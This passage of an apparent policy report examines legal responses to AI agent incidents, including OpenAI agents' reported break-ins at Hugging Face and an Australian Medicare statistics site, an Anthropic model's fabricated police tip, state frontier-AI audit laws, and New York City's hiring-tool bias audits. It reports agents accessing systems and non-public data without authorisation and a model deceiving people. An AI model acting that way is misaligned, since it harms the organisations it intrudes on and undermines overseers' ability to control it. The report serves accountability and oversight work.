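METR acknowledged that such investigations take time and suggested that narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner. Its proposal describes well what investigators need, but METR addressed it to the companies, which can decline. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates air crashes, can inspect wreckage and records and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, whether or not the airline cooperates. People suing over a crash cannot use the agency's conclusions about its cause as evidence, but they can use many of the facts it has gathered.

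### A senator's questions

On 9 September, Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI asking for the information that the investigation had left out. He asked for a complete timeline of the incident, including when the agents first behaved abnormally and what OpenAI did to contain them. He also asked why OpenAI had continued its evaluations after earlier signs of unauthorised activity and why it had limited the outside investigators' access. He gave the company until 1 October to respond.

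Hawley's letter alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue. He requested internal communications, logs, source code and OpenAI's agreements with the investigators. These documents could help show whether the allegation was true.

A letter from a senator does not legally oblige a company to produce documents. Congress can issue a subpoena if the company refuses, but Hugging Face could not force Congress to issue one and would have no right to see what OpenAI handed over. Hawley also asked in his letter who would be liable "when AI goes rogue", which suggests he did not think existing law gave a clear answer.

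### How Australia found out

Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia did not notice that an agent had broken in. The agent was researching public spending on medicine when it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

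| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the Medicare website |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard of the break-in |
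| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |
| 23 November | The minister releases the emails and text messages |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the break-in, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to email Services Australia, and the government took nine more to inform its senior officials.

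A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second of these delays, because such deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better or let someone else monitor them, which could be expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents. An outside auditor entitled to examine those records would need a lot of computing power to find a break-in that OpenAI had missed.

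OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that Services Australia uses for tips from the public about security flaws. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or other personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Without a lawsuit or a police investigation, the agency had no obvious way to demand more.

At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He accepted that it should have informed the affected organisations "much sooner". He also agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the break-in without the email. A right to request information would therefore have been of little use to the agency before the email.

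OpenAI told the hearing that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying victims was currently voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. Such a law could also help a developer that wants to disclose its agents' break-ins, because its competitors would have to disclose theirs too.

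Other developers have also been slow to find out what their agents had done. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a cybersecurity company writes that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model. The executive's company could profit from greater concern about such incidents, but he fairly points out that the guidance three US federal agencies published on them in October is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, which most victims don't do.

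In response to the Australian government, OpenAI apologised publicly, sent Kwon from the United States and provided technical help. The Italian news site Punto Informatico reports that the company also promised money to improve Australia's cyber defences. But a national government can regulate OpenAI and is a potential customer, so it has much more influence than a small business among the 100 organisations would.

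The government still could not control when the public learned of the break-in, and the released messages show that its staff worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The messages reveal more about the government than about OpenAI's internal discussions. They show that an email sat in an inbox for a day and a half, but they do not show everything OpenAI did in the month before sending it.

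### What existing law offered the victims

In the United States, victims might base a claim on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and allows some victims to sue. A company can generally sue if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Hugging Face could probably meet that requirement.

It would be harder to prove that OpenAI had the necessary state of mind. The Act's provisions on unauthorised access generally apply to people who access a computer intentionally or knowingly. OpenAI could argue that none of its staff intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. If Hawley's allegation is correct, Hugging Face might reply that OpenAI allowed the attack to continue, but courts have little experience applying such arguments to AI agents. OpenAI might also rely on the Act's bar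 on lawsuits for negligent software design.

Australian criminal law has a similar gap. The offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Police and prosecutors enforce it, and it gives the victim no right to sue. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary of press reports, states that the agent broke no current law. But according to the same article, the Australian Federal Police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether OpenAI committed one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

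Australia did not use the criminal law against OpenAI, although it could at least have asked the police to investigate. Albanese called the direct consequences of the break-in minor, which may explain why. The government also wants to work with frontier developers. The defence minister, Richard Marles, described engaging with them as one of the review's central recommendations.

Negligence would suit the facts better, since a victim does not have to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. The victim must show that OpenAI owed it a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and caused a loss that the law compensates. The last requirement could be hard to meet, because American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face would probably face that objection if it claimed for the staff time spent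 investigating the attack. Services Australia would have an even smaller loss to claim, especially if the agent took no personal information.

A negligence case that survived these objections would give Hugging Face access to discovery. Its lawyers could ask for much of what Hawley requested, including internal messages about when OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour, and a judge could order OpenAI to produce it. The lawyers could also question OpenAI's staff under oath. The investigators who visited OpenAI had none of these powers.

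Contract law can be simpler, because a company can break a contract without intending to. OpenAI publishes some of its models on Hugging Face, which requires users to accept its terms of service. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's agreement to those terms covered what its agents did. Services Australia would have a weaker case, because a visitor to a public website may never have agreed to its terms. An organisation could demand notice and access to records in a contract with a developer, but it would have to know in advance which developer's agents might break in.

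Hugging Face contacted the FBI while it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The FBI can demand records that a private company cannot. But prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a criminal case may not give the victim the information it most wants.

### Australia's plan for a regulator

On 10 November, Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator and introduce mandatory safety rules. The government plans to put the law to parliament in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the proposed rules would require developers to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly to the government, allow independent evaluations of their models, publish safety frameworks, and adapt to updated standards.

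*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on developers that break the rules. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. Developers operating in Australia could face a penalty for refusing an evaluation, so the institute would not have to rely on their goodwill, as its British counterpart does.

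The announcement followed a review of the Medicare break-in, and the government said it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Some commit it to very little. For example, the review recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting system with time limits. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

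The review also recommended considering changes to the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in, which would close the gap in the current law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too wealthy for fines to deter them.

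None of the announced powers would go to victims. The regulator would enforce the rules, the AI Safety Institute would test the models, and prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges under a new offence. Victims would have no right to an audit, to the results of the government's evaluations or to compensation. They might have a right to be told of a break-in. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* says developers would have to inform "affected parties", but the published list of obligations mentions only the government.

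In the Medicare case, informing the government would also have informed the victim. A private company such as Hugging Face would depend on officials to pass on the information. Officials might do so quickly if the company needed to repair its systems, but they might hold back details to protect an investigation or the developer's trade secrets. A law could avoid this by requiring the developer to notify both the government and any organisation whose systems its agents had entered.

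Most of the other powers could reasonably go to a regulator. The Medicare break-in caused too little financial loss to justify a lawsuit, but it exposed a monitoring failure that could cause serious harm next time. A regulator could penalise that failure without proving that anyone lost money. It could also examine incidents at several developers together, whereas each victim sees only its own.

But the plan could make it harder for victims to bring their own claims. The review suggested protecting developers that report incidents promptly, along the lines of Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that companies give them about cyberattacks. Such protection could encourage developers to admit mistakes early, but if parliament also barred victims from using these reports as evidence, a victim could not rely in court on a developer's admission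 that its agents had caused the damage.

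## American laws on frontier AI audits and who may enforce them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two start in January 2027. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. Like Australia's planned rules, all three laws create duties owed to the state. A developer that breaches these duties can face a penalty, but the laws do not give people at risk from its models a right to demand an audit.

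### What the three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

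Under SB 53, the developer largely decides what its framework promises. It has to describe how it sets danger thresholds and uses third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or require the developer to hire an auditor. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Biased hiring software or a chatbot that harms one child falls outside that definition.

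New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The main difference is that Illinois requires an audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the law's safety framework requirements. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor must have appropriate experience and get all the materials it needs, but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor also cannot have a financial interest in the developer.

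| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the public can read | Framework and reports on new models, with redactions | Framework and reports on new models | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
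| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services for some provisions | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can an injured person sue under it? | Not for the penalty, but the law doesn't expressly bar other suits | No | No |

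Employees in California can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a breach, and can recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. SB 53 gives no equivalent right to people injured by such a danger.

### The audits that lawmakers removed

California and New York both considered compulsory audits. An earlier draft of the California bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual audits of large developers from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its safety plan and sent a summary to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

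New York's legislature went further and passed an audit requirement in 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor then negotiated amendments, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has no audit requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

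A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above California's threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The safeguard in the earlier worked example cost $4 million, so a developer that expected a single $1 million penalty would save money by leaving it out. Total penalties could be higher if a court counted several violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a month-long breach is one violation or a separate violation each day.

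California added two more auditing laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a state scheme for "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. These laws could help a bank or hospital get a reliable assessment before buying an AI system. But developers have no duty to be assessed, so an injured person cannot use these laws to force an assessment.

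### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint, covered by Fortune (2026), concerned safeguards in OpenAI's framework meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguously worded but did not require these safeguards for this model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

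SB 53 makes a large developer liable to a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, which would otherwise be a voluntary commitment. The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework might not excuse a breach, because the law's exception for reasonable, good-faith conduct covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant.

The Midas Project could not take that question to court, because California law allows a suit for the penalty "only by the Attorney General" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law). The group could publicise its evidence and send it to the attorney general. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but a missing safeguard does not by itself count as an incident. The office must review developers' reports but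 "may" review those from the public. SB 53 also exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, so an outside group cannot use that law to look for further evidence in them.

The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not announce an investigation. SB 53 does not set a deadline for deciding whether to act on a complaint or require the attorney general to explain the decision. Courts are also very reluctant to order a public prosecutor to bring a case.

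A customer might have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice seek an injunction or their money back. Courts have allowed these suits over breaches of statutes that do not themselves let individuals sue, unless the legislature has barred such suits. SB 53 contains no express bar, so someone who paid for GPT-5.3-Codex could argue that its release was unlawful. The customer would still have to show that the missing safeguards caused the loss, and OpenAI could argue that the legislature meant only the attorney general to enforce the law. The Midas Project would have had a much weaker case, because it had presumably lost no money from the release.

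### The federal bill

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives with four colleagues. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provides for two kinds of audit.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. The developer would hire the auditor, as in Illinois. The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

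The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, the assessor would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not redact it before the government read it. Developers could redact the public version for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, and the department could review redactions that federal or state officials considered too broad. The bill gives the public no way to request such a review and exempts the reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act.

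Under the bill, a developer's safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model that brought large profits and useful research could meet this standard even if some of the people it put at risk received none of the benefits, and the bill would give those people no right to object.

The federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing breach would count as a separate violation. The Commerce Department could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

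An injured person could not sue the developer for breaking the new rules, and the bill would largely protect assessors from lawsuits as well. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct; negligence would not be enough. They would have to meet a higher standard of proof than usual in civil cases, and could not begin discovery until the assessor had a chance to seek dismissal. This protection might encourage more organisations to become assessors, since liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt one. But it would also remove a reason for assessors to be careful, leaving the loss of their licence as the main deterrent.

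The FRONTIER Act would also override state requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the sponsors mean to override. States could no longer give residents a right to audit a developer's handling of catastrophic risks. They could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, which would probably preserve ordinary negligence claims.

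LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its 23 July referral as the latest action. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. A rival proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

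### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to design a compulsory audit comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules already required these plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

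The system was producing false reports. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates from their chimneys, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit, which let their clients avoid penalties.

For about half the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could no longer reward a favourable report. Independent engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

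Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Pollution from these plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so choosing competent or reputable auditors would not have solved the problem on its own.

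None of the American audit schemes copies this design in full:

| Gujarat reform | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | The developer hires its auditor | The developer hires its auditor | The developer chooses from licensed organisations |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | No central pool | The developer may pay, but the fee cannot depend on the result | No central pool, but assessors must report where their money comes from |
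| Independent checks on auditors' work | State officials receive the audit report | Federal officials receive a redacted report | The Commerce Department can order further assessments to reproduce or validate findings |

Even with a ban on paying for good results, a developer can hire a different auditor next year, so an auditor who wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed assessors would face more scrutiny, since the Commerce Department could order a second assessment and revoke the licence of an assessor that failed to do its job. But the bill doesn't require regular checks, so an assessor might reasonably expect that no one will review its work. California's SB 813 lets developers avoid assessment altogether, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act include no audits.

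The Gujarat reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also involved measurements that another engineer could repeat with the same equipment. A second auditor could also repeat a standard test of an AI model, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Random checks would be most useful for the parts of an AI audit with a clear right answer, such as whether the developer ran a promised test before release.

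The Gujarat experiment gave people living near the factories no new legal rights. The auditors reported to a regulator that could punish polluters, and pollution fell. This is good evidence that a duty owed to the state can protect affected people if the auditors are honest and the state acts on their findings. But the Gujarat High Court had created the audit scheme in 1996, in a case about industrial pollution. Private auditors later undermined the scheme, and changing their incentives made it work better.

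### Can the state make developers speak?

Compulsory disclosure also faces a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak.

The objection draws on *Washington Post v. McManus*, a 2019 federal appeals court decision. Maryland had required websites that carried political advertisements, including newspapers' sites, to publish details about the buyers and keep records for the state to inspect. The court upheld an order preventing Maryland from enforcing these rules against the newspapers that had sued. It was concerned that the rules burdened political speech and brought the state into newsrooms.

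AI developers are in a different position because the new laws require them to describe their own products and safety practices. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has given states more freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. The date of an incident or the result of a safety test probably fits that description, but a developer's opinion of what makes a risk catastrophic may not.

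A second case is a greater threat to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court reasoned that this compelled companies to express views on contested questions. A developer could make a similar argument about having to explain its danger thresholds. California could reply that SB 53 concerns physical dangers from a product rather than the moderation of other people's speech.

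Lawmakers can reduce the risk by requiring developers to explain less in public. For example, a state agency could publish an audit report so that the developer would not have to post someone else's criticism on its website. A disclosure right for injured people could work like discovery, in which courts routinely compel parties to supply evidence for a particular dispute. The developer would give the claimant relevant documents under a protective order.

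### The case for leaving enforcement to the state

Lawmakers had reasons for leaving enforcement to attorneys general. The new laws contain vague terms, which a single office can interpret consistently, while hundreds of private suits might produce conflicting rulings. That office can also hire specialists and, like Australia's planned regulator, compare evidence from several developers.

Private enforcement could also attract opportunistic suits. Almost everyone is at some risk from a catastrophe, so letting everyone at risk sue would create millions of potential claimants. A rival could use an audit to learn trade secrets, and lawyers could file weak claims hoping that a developer would settle to avoid delaying a release.

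Illinois has faced this problem with its 2008 law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, which lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that a single case over employees' fingerprint scans could cost it more than $17 billion. But individuals also used the law to win a $650 million settlement from Facebook over facial recognition, without waiting for the attorney general to sue. The problem lay largely in how the law counted damages, which legislators could correct without abolishing private suits. In 2024, they limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company.

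Attorneys general have also acted against AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under general laws on product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But these were high-profile matters, and an attorney general has less political reason to pursue a disputed sentence in a safety framework.

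Legislators could keep the benefits of public enforcement and still let private parties sue when the authorities do not act. The federal Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter after 60 days' notice, unless the authorities are already pursuing the violation in court. A similar provision in SB 53 could limit claimants to a court order and send any penalties to the state, which would discourage people from suing for profit. The attorney general would then have had 60 days to take up the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the office had done nothing, the Midas Project could have asked a judge to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

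## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

The state laws on catastrophic AI risks do not cover biased hiring software, which New York City regulates separately under Local Law 144. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

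### Which tools need an audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify applicants for jobs or promotions. The city's rules narrow this definition. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters.

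Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 30% needs an audit, but one that reverses those weights doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights.

An employer with a covered tool must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse. They can also ask in writing what data the tool collects and where the data comes from, and the employer has 30 days to answer.

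These duties fall on employers, although most of them lease their tools from software vendors. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but either company can choose and pay the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

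### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The auditor makes the same comparison between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations such as Black women and Hispanic men.

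Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though anti-discrimination law still applies. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33.

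A ratio of 0.67 doesn't show whether the men and women were equally qualified, or whether human recruiters would have treated the women any better. Ratios from small samples are also unreliable, because chance alone can produce a large gap. The 0.33 ratio in the city's sample audit is based on only 12 Asian women.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. This method can miss bias among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio between their shares is 1, which indicates no disparity, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants and nearly all of those are men. Audits also don't have to cover age or disability.

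In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each group's ratio as if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group and the tool had either rejected or selected them all.

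In the example, suppose the tool selected 200 of 1,000 women, and the auditor does not know the sex of another 100 applicants. If all 100 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate falls to 18% and their ratio to 0.61. If all 100 were women it selected, the rate rises to 27% and the ratio to 0.91, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

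Readers may also learn little about an employer from its published audit, because auditors can combine data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues thought that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies had probably published some of the same results for tools made by the vendor HireVue. Someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell from such results how JetBlue uses the tool. Auditors can also use test data if they have too little real data, and at least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores.

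### Employers that publish nothing

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 employers with published audits and 13 with notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had audits and 12 had notices.

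Employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The students mostly checked employers that hire Cornell graduates, and they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then decided not to publish them, which is some evidence of evasion.

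The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although the auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios.

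Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result, since rejected applicants could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. If publishing the result raised an employer's chance of losing a $6 million case by ten percentage points, it would cost the employer $600,000 on average, more than a full year of maximum fines.

The law may still have done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law's main benefit may come from making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. But the available data are not enough to tell whether hiring became fairer.

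### What the city did about it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer gave no notice would struggle to do either, because she would have learned about the tool from that notice.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department received two complaints in two years, according to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The post also reports that when the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, operators directed only three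 of them correctly.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The true number of violations could be much higher, because neither review covered employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The promised changes include staff training and more reviews on the department's own initiative. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

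There is little sign so far that these promises have led to penalties. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page doesn't mention any, but it still says that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, so it may be out of date. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

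Applicants cannot enforce Local Law 144 themselves if the department does not act, because the law contains no private right of action. It does preserve any right to sue that they have under other laws, so an applicant who suspects discrimination can still bring a discrimination case, but she has to prove much more than a missing audit.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software, and none hired him. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says employers make the hiring decisions.

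Mobley relied on laws that are much older than AI hiring tools. His case rests on *disparate impact*, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Mobley files a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) |
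| February 2023 | He sues Workday |
| 16 May 2025 | Judge Rita Lin lets him invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim |
| 20 August 2025 | Workday's deadline for identifying customers that use its HiredScore features |
| 7 March 2026 | Deadline for other applicants to join |
| 22 June 2026 | Lin allows most of the challenged claims to proceed |

The May 2025 order preliminarily certified a "collective action", in which people with similar claims can each choose to join a single lawsuit. Workday had objected that the applicants differed too much from one another. Lin found them "alike in the central way that matters", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Workday can contest the certification again after discovery.

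The website AI Standard of Care reports that Lin extended the case in July 2025 to HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday sells, and set the deadline for naming the customers that used it. Applicants usually know which employers rejected them but not which software those employers used, so the customers' names could help them find out whether they have a claim.

In June 2026, Workday argued that California's anti-discrimination law did not protect applicants in other states. Judge Lin disagreed, because the applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if the employer was. Under California law, a company that carries out hiring tasks for an employer can be liable for its own discrimination.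 Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

### What the applicants gained by suing

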